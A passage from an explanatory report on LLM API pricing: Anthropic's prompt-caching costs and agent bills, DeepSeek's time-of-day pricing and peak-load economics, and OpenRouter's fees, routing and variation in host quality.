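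A stored record lasts five minutes by default, and each read renews it for another five at no extra charge. The five minutes run from the start of a request, so if the model takes four minutes to answer, the next request has to begin within about a minute to reuse the record. The newest models cache only prompts of 512 tokens or more, and some older ones need 4,096. If a prompt is below the minimum, the customer gets no error message and pays the full input price every time.

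### The multipliers and the break-even point

On 25 November 2026, Anthropic listed these standard prices per million tokens:

| Model | Fresh input | Write, 5 minutes | Write, 1 hour | Read | Read as a multiple of input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $10.00 | $16.00 | $0.20 | 0.025 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 0.05 | $20.00 |
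| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.00 | $0.10 | 0.05 | $10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.125 | $0.20 | $0.01 | 0.1 | $0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $6.25 | $10.00 | $0.50 | 0.1 | $25.00 |

On every model, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price, and storing it for an hour costs twice the input price. Reading stored text costs 0.1 times the input price on most models, as it did on every model in June 2026, before the price cuts later that year. Reading stored text now costs the same on Fable 5.2 as on Opus 5.5, although new input text costs twice as much on Fable.

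These multipliers combine with the service tiers. Batch processing halves all the prices, so an Opus 5.5 read costs $0.10. Fast mode doubles the prices and produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly.

To find out when caching pays, suppose a customer sends a text once and then uses it N more times. Let w be the write multiplier and r the read multiplier. In units of the ordinary input price, the customer pays 1 + N without caching and w + rN with it. Caching is cheaper when

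w + rN < 1 + N, or N > (w − 1) / (1 − r).

With a read multiplier of 0.1, the break-even threshold for a five-minute write is 0.25 / 0.9 = 0.28, so one read is enough. For a one-hour write, it is 1 / 0.9 = 1.11, so the customer needs two reads. The lower read multipliers barely change these thresholds. On Fable 5.2, the one-hour threshold is 1.03, so the customer still needs two reads.

N can also be an average over many texts. If a company caches every shopper's first question and only one shopper in five asks another within five minutes, N is 0.2 and the company loses money on caching.

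### The agent's bill with caching

In the 100-step run above, each step writes its 2,000 new tokens and reads everything before them. At Opus 5.5 rates:

- writes: 200,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $1.00
- reads: 9,900,000 × $0.20 / 1,000,000 = $1.98

The input for 100 steps on Opus 5.5 costs $2.98 instead of $40.40. It would cost $3.98 on Fable 5.2 and $6.20 on Opus 5, which has a higher read price. The cost of reads still grows with the square of the number of steps, so 200 steps on Opus 5.5 would cost $9.96, more than three times as much as 100.

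These figures assume that every read finds its record. If a fifth of the history's tokens had expired and the agent had to write them again, the 100 steps would cost $12.48. A missed read costs 25 times as much as a successful one on Opus 5.5, so the share of reads that succeed affects the bill more than the choice between Opus and Fable.

Pauses are the usual cause of missed reads. Someone who runs the agent may stop to check its work, and after five minutes the agent has to write its whole history again at $5 per million tokens instead of reading it at $0.20. One-hour writes prevent this but would add 60 cents to the run ($3 more per million on 200,000 tokens). With a single pause of between five minutes and an hour, they save money only if the pause comes after the history has passed 125,000 tokens, at about step 63.

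Claude Code stores the main conversation for an hour for subscribers within their plan's allowance. For customers who pay by use, it defaults to five minutes because the writes are cheaper, but they can change the setting.

Changing the model also means starting with an empty cache, since each model has its own. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much as Opus 5.5 for every kind of token, but an agent that switches to it with 200,000 tokens of history pays 50 cents to write them to the cache, whereas reading them from the cache with Opus would have cost 4 cents. If the agent switches for one step, Sonnet has to generate about 46,000 tokens before its cheaper output makes up the difference. On most models, changing the effort setting mid-session also empties the cache.

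An agent can also shorten its history. Claude Code's compaction command has the model summarise the conversation and then continues from the summary. If the agent does this after step 50 and the summary is 10,000 tokens long, the request costs 2 cents to read the history and 20 cents for the output. The agent then carries 10,000 old tokens instead of 100,000, and the whole run costs about $2.35 rather than $2.98. The saving is modest because reads are already cheap, and the model loses whatever the summary leaves out.

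### What a read costs the seller

In *Watch out for cache read costs*, Alderson works through a heavier example, in which an agent starts with 60,000 tokens and adds 5,500 a turn. Over 100 turns on Opus 5, cache reads cost $16.31 of the $21.34 total, or 76%. At the lower Opus 5.5 rates, the same run would cost about $10.55, and reads would still make up 62%.

Alderson compares the charge with the price of memory. If each turn takes two minutes and the record uses 30 kilobytes per token, the session occupies about 10 gigabytes for 3.3 hours. The customer would pay around 50 cents per gigabyte-hour on Opus 5, or 20 cents at the Opus 5.5 rate. Amazon rents out ordinary cloud memory for well under one cent per gigabyte-hour, and Alderson concludes that reads are very profitable for the sellers.

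Storage is only part of the cost, as Alderson acknowledges. The seller also has to get the record to the right GPU, which reads it again for every token it writes. An H100 takes about 3 milliseconds to read 10 gigabytes, or 1.5 seconds over an answer of 500 tokens. At $2 an hour for the GPU, that costs less than a tenth of a cent per turn. Storing the record for two minutes costs at most a third of a cent. Storage and GPU reading together cost less than half a cent per turn, while the customer pays an average of 6.5 cents per turn for cache reads on Opus 5.5.

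The weak point in this estimate is the size of Claude's record, which outsiders do not know. Alderson puts DeepSeek's at about 5 gigabytes for a million tokens, or 5 kilobytes per token, because it is heavily compressed. If Claude's were 300 kilobytes per token, ten times Alderson's guess for Claude, storage and reading would cost up to about 4 cents a turn, and the margin on reads would look ordinary.

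In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much work a cache saves by running a model with 1.5 billion weights on a laptop graphics card, with prompts of about 65,000 tokens. Processing a prompt took 48.1 seconds from scratch and 0.21 seconds when it was already in the cache, and the computing cost was 237 times lower with the cache. Anthropic's read discount is 10- to 40-fold, so buyers would receive only part of a saving that large. The measurement leaves out the cost of keeping the prompt in the cache, and a small model on a laptop is a poor guide to the costs of a large one in a data centre.

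### A proposal to charge for text by its age

With a flat read price, there is no limit to what a customer can pay for one sentence, because every later step adds another read. Lu and colleagues propose a price that falls as the text gets older:

price of a stored token = P × gᵃ

The price of resending a token could be set at P × g^a, where P is the ordinary input price, a is the token's age in steps (0 the first time the agent resends it), and g is a number below 1, such as 0.95. Since 1 + g + g² + … adds up to 1 / (1 − g), the repeated charges for one token cannot exceed 20 times P when g is 0.95. If each step adds the same amount of text, the charge per step for resending history also levels off, so the total for a session grows in proportion to its length instead of the square of its length.

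The limit is high compared with Anthropic's current prices. In the 100-step run on Opus 5.5, the input would cost $13.62 at the age-based price and $2.98 with caching. A token would have to be 59 steps old before its age-based price fell below the flat read price. Even at 500 steps, when the history would fill Opus 5.5's million-token context window, caching would cost less in total.

Lu and colleagues found the age-based price more competitive partly because they assumed that only 80% of reads hit the cache. They simulated 2,000 users at the prices of the Chinese model Qwen3.8-flash, whose cached input costs an eighth as much as its fresh input. The average bill fell by 11.4% and the 99th-percentile bill by 42%, but the median bill rose by 58.9%. With two sets of prices from DeepSeek, which discounts cached text much more deeply, the average bill rose. The largest bills fell in all three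 cases, so the proposal mainly protects users from large bills for very long sessions, and people with short sessions pay for that protection.

Age is also a poor measure of what old text is worth. Lu and colleagues tested this by asking a model questions about 100 legal contracts. Replacing the passage that contained the answer lowered the quality score by about 0.22, while moving the passage changed it by 0.06 at most. In simulated agent sessions, deleting any one early observation cut the success rate from 100% to 1% or less. However, a seller can compute age without looking at the content.

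The proposal also aims to make it easier to change sellers. A new seller has no record of the conversation, so it does not discount the old text. Lu and colleagues sent the same 100,000-token history to a DeepSeek model that had it in its cache and to a Qwen model that did not, and the Qwen request cost about 25 times as much. Under their rule, the new seller would also discount old text once it could verify the text's age, but no seller offers this.

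### The tokenizer change in Opus 4.7

The same text also came to 1.38 times as many tokens with the Qwen model in that test. Anthropic's customers saw a similar increase with Opus 4.7, which had a new tokenizer but the same list price. Later Claude models also use this tokenizer. Anthropic said it produces roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content, and attributed the change to better text processing. Its November 2026 price list puts the increase at about 30%.

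Some outside counts are higher. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* cites the developer Abhishek Ray, who measured 1.325 times as many tokens on average for material from Claude Code and 1.47 times for technical documentation. Summerville, in *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, compared usage that moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 on OpenRouter, a platform that resells many companies' models, and found that costs rose by less, 12% to 27%, except on short prompts. Most of that usage was programming, so other customers may have seen different changes.

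Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 4.6, but the same text contains about 30% more tokens, so fresh text and output of the same length cost about 4% more (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Only cache reads are clearly cheaper, at about 26 cents for text that cost 50 cents with Opus 4.6.

Token limits also cover less text with the new tokenizer. A window of a million tokens holds about 23% less than before.

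### Long prompts

In August 2025, Anthropic raised the limit on prompts for Claude Sonnet 4 from 200,000 tokens to a million and added a surcharge. For prompts over 200,000 tokens, the price per million tokens was $6 for input and $22.50 for output, instead of $3 and $15. Anthropic attributed the surcharge to the extra computing that long prompts need. Willison (2025) wrote in *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* that he had not seen Anthropic vary a price with prompt length before. The higher price applied to the whole request, as at OpenAI and Google. Cached tokens counted towards the threshold, so reusing old text could push an agent's request over it.

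Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced in March 2026 that the two models would no longer carry a surcharge for long prompts. Most later Claude models also have one rate for every prompt length, so a request with 900,000 tokens costs the same per token as one with 9,000.

For agents, this can outweigh a difference in list price. In Alderson's example, a 20-turn run cost $2.16 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.32 on Opus 5. A 100-turn run cost $36.20 on Sol and $21.34 on Opus 5. By then the history had passed OpenAI's threshold for long prompts, and OpenAI applied its surcharge to every turn after that.

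Claude Haiku 5.5 is the exception among Anthropic's recent models because all its prices are five times as high when a prompt has more than 100,000 tokens, including cached ones. The higher prices are $0.50 for input, $2.50 for output and $0.05 for reads. In the 100-step run, the agent crosses the threshold at step 51, so input costs 3.7 cents for the first 50 steps and 43.5 cents for the last 50. The input would have cost 12.4 cents in total at the lower prices, so a Haiku agent has much more to gain than an Opus agent from summarising its history early. Anthropic recommends Haiku for classifying, extracting and routing, which mostly involve short prompts.

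### The hourly charge for managed agents

Claude Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs the agent's software as well as the model. Customers pay the usual token prices plus $0.08 for each hour that a session is running. Anthropic measures this time to the millisecond and does not charge while the agent waits for a person to reply or approve an action. The fee replaces the $0.05 hourly charge for the container in which an agent runs code.

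Anthropic's example is a one-hour programming session on Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. The tokens cost $0.50 and the hourly fee is $0.08, for a total of $0.58. If 40,000 of the input tokens are cache reads, the total falls to $0.428, of which the fee is 19%. The fee is a smaller share of the cost in longer runs. If the 100-step run took an hour, the fee would add less than 3% to the $2.98 for input, before any charge for output.

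Managed sessions get no batch discount and cache text for five minutes by default. A session that waits overnight for approval adds nothing to the hourly charge, but its cache expires. If it has 200,000 tokens of history on Opus 5.5, its next step costs $1.00 in cache writes, the same as 12.5 hours of running time.

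## How DeepSeek prices by the time of day

DeepSeek charges twice as much for its API during Chinese working hours as it does in the rest of the week. Customers who avoid those hours get the lower rate with no delay, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic offer discounts at any hour for requests that can wait. DeepSeek introduced time-of-day pricing in August 2026 together with a large price increase, so even the lower rate is higher than the old price.

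### The small model's price since April

DeepSeek launched V4 Flash, the smaller of its two V4 models, in April 2026. APIYI (2026), which resells DeepSeek's models, gave the first prices in a notice to customers. New prices then took effect at 16:00 UTC on 16 August, which was midnight in Beijing, and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* still listed them on 8 September. On 10 September, V4.1 Flash replaced V4 Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports its rates. Prices are per million tokens, and the example request has 2,000 input tokens and 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer.

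| Model and period | Cached input | Fresh input | Output | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash, before 16 August | $0.0028 | $0.14 | $0.28 | 0.08 cents |
| V4 Flash from 16 August, off-peak | $0.007 | $0.22 | $0.66 | 0.18 cents |
| V4 Flash from 16 August, peak | $0.014 | $0.44 | $1.32 | 0.35 cents |
| V4.1 Flash from 10 September, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 0.15 cents |
| V4.1 Flash from 10 September, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 | $1.20 | 0.30 cents |

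In August, DeepSeek described the off-peak price as half the peak price, which sounds like a discount. Compared with the old price, though, off-peak output rose from $0.28 to $0.66:

0.66 / 0.28 = 2.36, an increase of 136%.

The increase was 371% at peak hours. A customer who moved every request to nighttime still paid more than twice as much for output as in July.

With V4.1 Flash, the off-peak price of output fell by 9%, fresh input by 32% and cached input by 57%. DeepSeek (2026) attributes the cut to a model that costs less to serve. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion weights but uses only 8 billion of them to read a token and 16 billion to write one. Its stored record of earlier text needs a quarter of the GPU memory and an eighth of the disk space that V4 Flash needed.

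This matters most for agents. The input for the 100-step run in the previous section would have cost 5.6 cents on V4 Flash before August and 11.3 cents off-peak after the increase. On V4.1 Flash it costs 6.0 cents off-peak, so the September cut reversed most of the increase in input cost for this kind of work. Output still costs more than twice as much as in April.

DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash on 17 October but had not changed its prices by 19 October, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). By then, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna cost less than V4.1 Flash for fresh input and output at any hour. DeepSeek was cheaper only for cached input, at $0.003 off-peak and $0.006 at peak, compared with $0.01 for Luna.

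### Which hours count as peak

Peak hours run from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday, which is 35 of the week's 168 hours. In Beijing, that is 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m., the working day except for a lunch break. In New York, peak hours fall in the evening and early morning, so American office hours are off-peak. A company in Berlin pays the peak rate until 11 a.m. in winter.

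DeepSeek at first charged the peak rate at weekends too, but stopped on 23 August. On 19 September it clarified that Chinese public holidays are also off-peak, as 金融界's *DeepSeek发布API峰谷时间说明，调休上班周末及中国法定节假日全天均按空闲时段计费* (2026) reported. The off-peak rate also applies to the weekend days that China turns into working days to make up for long holidays. Because the price follows the calendar rather than the actual load on the machines, requests on one such day, Sunday 20 September, cost half as much as they would have on the Monday, even though many Chinese offices were open.

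A company that sends 10,000 of the example requests to V4.1 Flash pays $30 at peak and $15 off-peak. It can get the off-peak price by starting the job at 6 p.m. Beijing time, and the answers still arrive at normal speed.

### Why DeepSeek raised its prices

DeepSeek first planned a smaller change. On 29 June it told subscribers by email that it would double the price of its V4 models at peak hours and leave the off-peak price alone. It said it was doing this to distribute resources better and "enhance service stability" (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). On 6 August the company warned of a possibly substantial increase, and a week later it published the new rates. In its change log, it again said it wanted to allocate resources "more reasonably" and encourage users to schedule their tasks (PYMNTS, *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour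 Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels*).

That reason explains the gap between peak and off-peak prices but not the size of the increase. A million output tokens from V4 Pro, the larger model, cost 6 yuan before August. The June plan would have kept that price off-peak and charged 12 yuan at peak, but the August prices were 13.5 yuan off-peak and 27 yuan at peak. The peak price was therefore 4.5 times the old price, because DeepSeek raised prices at all hours by a factor of 2.25 and charged twice as much at peak.

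For V4 Pro, part of the general increase reversed an earlier cut. In May, DeepSeek made a 75% discount permanent, which brought the output price to $0.87, implying an original price of $3.48. The August peak price of $3.96 is 14% above that original price, and the off-peak price of $1.98 is 43% below it. V4 Flash had no such discount, yet its prices rose by about the same factor.

APIYI's explanation is that DeepSeek was short of computing capacity. It points out that DeepSeek rejects new requests from an account that already has 500 running on V4 Pro or 2,500 on V4 Flash. Sellers also use such limits to stop one customer from crowding out others, so this is weak evidence of a shortage. The September price cut fits the explanation better, since it came with a model that lets the same machines serve more users.

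DeepSeek also had a financial motive. Rai (2026) reported at the time, in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, that it was raising money and preparing to list its shares. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Baidu's cloud service also raised prices in 2026. The average output price of eight Chinese sellers rose from 12.2 yuan per million tokens in the first quarter of 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Morgan Stanley report cited by The Standard.

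### Peak-load pricing

Electricity companies have long charged more at busy times, and economists call the argument for this peak-load pricing. It starts from the question of which customers make the seller buy more equipment.

Suppose a GPU costs $42 a day to own, whether or not anyone uses it, and can generate 10 million tokens an hour, using 2 cents' worth of electricity per million tokens. Customers keep every GPU busy for seven hours a day, and some GPUs sit idle for the other 17.

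A new customer who arrives at night uses a GPU that the seller already owns. The only extra cost is electricity, 2 cents per million tokens. A new customer who arrives at the peak finds no free GPU, so the seller has to buy another. That GPU costs $42 a day, and the seller needs it only during the seven peak hours, when it writes 70 million tokens. Each million has to bring in $42 / 70 = $0.60 to pay for the GPU, plus the 2 cents:

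peak price = running cost + capacity cost = $0.02 + $0.60 = $0.62

off-peak price = running cost = $0.02

With these prices, the peak customers pay for all the hardware. A single price between the two would be lower than the cost of providing peak tokens, so more people would use the service at the peak and the seller would need more GPUs. It would also turn away night customers who would pay more than 2 cents.

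The peak price in this example is 31 times the off-peak price, while DeepSeek's peak price is only twice its off-peak price. In the formula, a ratio of two would mean that the capacity cost of a peak token equals its running cost. Since a GPU costs far more to own than to power, DeepSeek's prices do not fit the simple version of the argument.

### DeepSeek's disclosure of 2025

In March 2025, DeepSeek published figures on the cost of serving V3 and R1, its main models at the time. They also help explain the small gap between its peak and off-peak prices. Over 24 hours, the models read 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from the cache, and wrote 168 billion output tokens, as The Decoder reported. The work took an average of 1,814 Nvidia H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 made for export to China, and 2,224 at the busiest time, according to Lee, in *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins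 on LLM inference?*

DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each GPU, so 1,814 GPUs would cost $87,072 a day (1,814 × 24 × $2). Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reports a theoretical revenue of $562,027 a day. The profit would be 545% of the cost, or 84.5% of revenue, which is the more usual way to state a margin.

The revenue figure assumes that customers paid for every token at the full price of R1, the more expensive model. R1 cost $0.14 per million tokens for cached input, $0.55 for fresh input and $2.19 for output:

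342,300 × $0.14 + 265,700 × $0.55 + 168,000 × $2.19 ≈ $562,000,

with the tokens counted in millions. DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower. It charged for only some of its services, and people used its chatbot for free on the web and in the app. V3 cost about half as much as R1, and both models had a discount at night. The company did not publish its real revenue. By its own cost figure, it needed to collect only 15.5% of the theoretical amount to cover the GPU rent.

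The cost figure also leaves out training and staff, because it covers only GPU time. Lee puts the rent of comparable GPUs at $1.75 to $2.50 an hour. At $2.50, the theoretical profit would fall from 545% of cost to 416%.

These figures are for models and prices that DeepSeek has since replaced. If DeepSeek listed its shares, it would have to publish its accounts, which would provide newer figures. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* that DeepSeek had talked to the broker CITIC Securities about listing in Shanghai and might apply as early as the end of 2026. DeepSeek had not commented on these reports by 10 September.

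### Does a ratio of two make sense?

The GPU counts show that DeepSeek's load was fairly even in 2025. Even if all 2,224 GPUs were busy for seven hours, the other 17 hours must have averaged

(1,814 × 24 − 2,224 × 7) / 17 = 1,645 GPUs,

or 74% of the maximum. If night prices fell to the cost of electricity, enough customers might move to create a new peak at night. The night customers would then make the seller buy hardware too, and would have to pay part of its cost. In that case, the two prices need to differ only enough to keep the load level.

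The Decoder reported that DeepSeek moved its GPUs to research and training when demand fell at night. A customer's request at night then displaces research, so its cost includes the value of that research. Suppose an hour of GPU time is worth $1.31 to the research team in the example above. That adds 13 cents per million tokens to the off-peak price, raising it to 15 cents. The 17 off-peak hours now contribute about $22 of the GPU's $42 a day. Peak customers have to pay the remaining $20, or 28 cents per million tokens, and electricity brings their price to 30 cents. This is twice the off-peak price, the same ratio as at DeepSeek.

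A margin for training and profit can have the same effect. Adding 58 cents to each of the original prices, $0.62 and $0.02, gives $1.20 and $0.60, which match V4.1 Flash's output prices. The example's costs are invented, so the match is not evidence of DeepSeek's actual costs. But the example shows that outsiders cannot work out those costs from the ratio alone.

DeepSeek also doubles the price of every kind of token on every model at peak. Its costs probably do not rise so uniformly, because reading cached text mostly uses memory and storage, while writing output keeps the GPUs busy for much longer. A tariff that followed costs closely would have a different peak multiplier for each kind of token. DeepSeek may have chosen a factor of two simply because customers can remember it.

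### The night discounts of 2025

DeepSeek had varied its prices by time of day before. From 26 February 2025, it charged half the usual price for V3 and a quarter of the usual price for R1 between 12:30 a.m. and 8:30 a.m. Beijing time. It did this to reduce spikes in demand, according to BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025). Those hours were 11:30 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. in New York, so American customers got the discount for much of their working day.

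The discounts made the two models equally cheap at night. Output normally cost $1.10 per million tokens on V3 and $2.19 on R1, and the discounts cut both prices to about 55 cents. R1 has the same design and size as V3, so a token costs about the same to serve on either model. R1's higher daytime price was therefore a premium for its better answers, which DeepSeek gave up at night to use more of its server capacity.

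The 2025 scheme applied the lower price for a third of the week, whereas since August 2026 the lower price has applied for 79% of the week. The 2025 scheme left the daytime price unchanged, so nobody paid more. DeepSeek ended the discounts in September 2025, as it told customers in a letter (*Important Update*, 2025).

### How resellers responded

APIYI, which resells DeepSeek's models, considered passing on both the peak and off-peak rates but decided to charge the peak rate all day. Its billing system could not change prices by the hour, though APIYI says it could have added that feature. It chose a single rate mainly because, when it reaches DeepSeek's limit on simultaneous requests, it sends the extra ones to BytePlus and Alibaba Cloud, which charge it more.

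APIYI says it makes no profit from the arrangement. If 60% of its V4 Flash output fell in peak hours and all of it came from DeepSeek, it would pay 0.6 × $1.32 + 0.4 × $0.66 = $1.06 per million tokens and charge $1.32, leaving 26 cents that could go to backup suppliers. APIYI's customers save nothing by running jobs at night, so they have no reason to move their work out of peak hours, when DeepSeek wants to reduce demand.

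Other sellers chose lower flat prices for the same model. Yotta Labs charged $0.33 for input and $0.99 for output in October, halfway between DeepSeek's two August rates. SiliconFlow's *关于DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* lists $0.22 for input and $0.66 for output, the same as DeepSeek's August off-peak rate.

A flat price appeals most to customers who work in Chinese office hours, because those who work at other times can pay less by buying from DeepSeek directly. A reseller that bought every token from DeepSeek and charged a price halfway between the peak and off-peak prices would lose money if more than half of its tokens fell in peak hours. Because V4 Flash is an open-weight model, a seller can avoid that risk by running it on its own machines.

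## How OpenRouter sells one open model from many hosts

Yotta Labs, SiliconFlow and other hosts each set their own price for DeepSeek's V4 Flash. To get the best offer, a buyer would need an account with each host and would have to keep comparing their offers. OpenRouter, an aggregator, does this for its customers. A customer opens one account and names a model, and OpenRouter sends each request to a host that runs it. The platform handled 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026, up from 12 billion in February 2024, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026).

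*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 hosts on OpenRouter by November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. Fourteen of the open-weight models had at least ten hosts each, while most closed models had a single seller. When a closed model has several sellers, as Claude does, their prices are almost identical. Hosts of the same open-weight model often charge very different prices, so the choice of host matters most for these models.

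### What OpenRouter charges

OpenRouter charges customers the host's posted price without markup, plus a fee when they buy credits. On 28 November 2026, the fee was 5.5%, with a minimum of $0.80, or 5% for payments in cryptocurrency. Credits are held in dollars, unlike those of Poe, an aggregator with its own currency. The request that costs 2.4 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol costs 2.53 cents through OpenRouter with the 5.5% fee.

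Because of the minimum fee, someone who buys $5 of credits pays a fee of 16%, and the rate falls to 5.5% only for purchases of about $14.55 or more. Companies on the Business plan pay 8%, according to OpenRouter, and larger customers negotiate a contract.

OpenRouter's fee used to include a fixed charge of 35 cents. When OpenRouter removed it, the fee on a $25 purchase fell from $1.67 to $1.38, according to its *Simplifying Our Platform Fee* (2025). The fee rose from $0.61 to $0.80 on a $5 purchase and from $52.98 to $55.00 on a $1,000 purchase.

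Customers who already have accounts with the hosts and want only the routing can give OpenRouter their own access keys, and the hosts then bill them directly. OpenRouter charges nothing for the first $25,000 of such use each month, measured at list price, and 5% of any use above that. A company that uses $40,000 a month would pay OpenRouter $750 in fees, compared with $2,200 if it bought the same amount in credits.

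OpenRouter charges a percentage fee on credits, so it earns less per token when it finds a cheaper host. It collects 5.5 cents when a million tokens cost $1 and 2.75 cents when they cost 50 cents. Its routing favours cheap hosts anyway. Customers can switch easily, so an aggregator that steered them to expensive hosts would probably lose their business.

### How a request reaches a host

According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, OpenRouter by default picks at random among the cheapest hosts that have had no significant outages in the last 30 seconds, weighting each by one over the square of its price. If the chosen host fails, OpenRouter sends the request to another, trying hosts with recent outages last.

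Suppose three hosts charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, and the $2 host has just had an outage. The $1 host has a weight of 1 and the $3 host a weight of 1/9, so they receive 90% and 10% of the requests. If all three were working, the shares would be 73%, 18% and 8%. Splitting the requests costs more than always using the cheapest host, but it keeps one host from receiving all of them.

According to OpenRouter, customers can turn off the default weighting by setting their own order of hosts. They can also add a suffix to the model's name. "Floor" sorts hosts by price, "nitro" by speed, and "exacto" by signs of quality, mainly how reliably the host's version of the model calls tools.

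### List prices and effective prices

The host with the lowest list price may not have the lowest bill. Suppose one host charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $0.03 for cached input, and another charges $0.20 for all input. An agent whose input is 90% old text pays an effective price of

0.9 × $0.03 + 0.1 × $0.30 = $0.057

per million input tokens at the first host and $0.20 at the second. The first host has the higher list price but costs less than a third as much. An agent that changes hosts halfway through a task also loses its cached text, just as it does when it changes models.

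This is why an effective price is given beside the list price. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, compares models by effective price and finds that caching brings these prices below list prices.

The difference also affects research on the market. Demirer and colleagues used list prices and token counts from OpenRouter's public pages and found that the average price per token stayed about the same during 2025. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used OpenRouter's own records under licence, including what each account spent on each model each day. It found that the price customers actually paid fell by about 30% in 2025, and by about half between January 2024 and April 2026. Later in that longer period, cache reads grew to between 40% and 50%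 of all tokens.

### What a higher price buys

Hosts of an open-weight model start from the same weights but may run them differently. Many store the weights with fewer bits to save memory, which can make the answers worse. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a buyer can tell good hosts from bad ones by price.

Researchers sent requests for six open models through a public aggregator, specifying the host for each request and turning off automatic switching to other hosts. For each host they recorded accuracy, cost, waiting time and how often it answered. Short tasks included multi-step maths, extracting facts from text and classifying sentiment. They also ran longer tests, with 150 questions each from GSM8K (school maths) and MMLU (general knowledge), and 100 programming problems from HumanEval. They repeated the measurements 13 and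 43 days after the first round.

These are the results for the short maths task. The last column compares the most expensive host with the cheapest one that met the accuracy and reliability rule explained below.

| Model | Hosts | Highest price as a multiple of lowest | Accuracy across hosts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 8.8 | 56–85% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 6.1 | 40–75% | 79% |
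| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 | 2.3 | 100% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 2.0 | 80–85% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 1.9 | 53–72% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4 | 1.5 | 100% | 31% |

Higher-priced hosts tended to be faster. In the longer tests, the median rank correlation between price and waiting time was −0.61, and the correlation was negative in all 21 comparisons. A value of −1 would mean that a more expensive host always had a shorter wait. Demirer and colleagues also found that higher-priced hosts generated tokens faster. Price had almost no relation to accuracy (median correlation 0.05) or availability (0.00).

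A host could also do well on one task and badly on another. One host's version of Llama 3.3 70B nearly matched its rivals on general knowledge but did noticeably worse on code and very badly on multi-step reasoning. Hosts label their versions with the number of bits they use per weight, but two hosts with the same label could still differ sharply in accuracy.

He and colleagues then chose the cheapest host that came within five percentage points of the most accurate one and answered more than 90% of requests. Across the 18 combinations of model and short task, the chosen host cost a median of 50% less than the most expensive one. For classifying sentiment with Llama 3.1 8B, every host had perfect accuracy, so they could choose one that charged $0.025 per million tokens, saving 89%. For maths with the same model, they had to choose the most expensive host, at $0.22 per million tokens.

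The saving depends on which host the rule is compared with. Few careful buyers would choose the most expensive host, and OpenRouter's default already leans towards the cheapest. The rule cost 57% more on average than always using the cheapest host, but it avoided that host in the 5 of 18 combinations where it fell below the quality floor. The most expensive host fell below the floor in 3. Measuring quality therefore protects buyers who choose by price alone from poor answers, and saves money for those who pay extra for quality.

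The tests are small for the differences they are meant to detect. If a host gets 75% of 150 questions right, chance can easily move its score by 3 or 4 points, which is close to the 5-point margin. When He and colleagues required statistical confidence that a host was within the margin, the median saving on 14 longer tests fell from 55% to 46%. Most of the saving remained because the most accurate host was often much cheaper than the most expensive one.

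Cheap hosts were also slow. Among hosts with acceptable quality, the slowest 5% of answers took a median of 7.8 times as long at the cheapest host as at the fastest. A buyer who required an answer within 10 seconds paid 19% more than one with no time limit. With a limit of one second, only half of the combinations had a suitable host, and the cost was 2.6 times as high.

The best host also changed over time, although posted prices rarely did. The rule picked a different host in 4 of 17 combinations after 13 days, and in 2 of 18 over the next 30 days. Hosts recovered from outages, limited the number of requests, left the market or got worse without notice. OpenRouter's default routing reacts to outages and prices but does not test answers, so a buyer who needs accurate answers has to test them or use a quality setting.

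### Do buyers use more when the price is lower?

Aubakirova and colleagues compared the price and use of models on OpenRouter and found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. At that rate, a model that costs ten times as much as another would be used only 11% to 15% less. This doesn't necessarily mean that buyers hardly care about price.

Comparing usage across models with different prices does not give a demand curve, which describes how much of one product people would buy at different prices with everything else unchanged. Here the product changes along with the price. Suppose a small model at $1 has 100 billion tokens a day and a much stronger model at $10 has 90 billion. Buyers accept $10 because the second model is stronger. If the seller of the small model also charged $10, most of its customers would leave, even though the two usage figures together suggest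 that price makes little difference.

Hosts offer a better test, since they sell the same model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues used 32,539 daily observations of how many tokens each host sold of each open-weight model. They estimated

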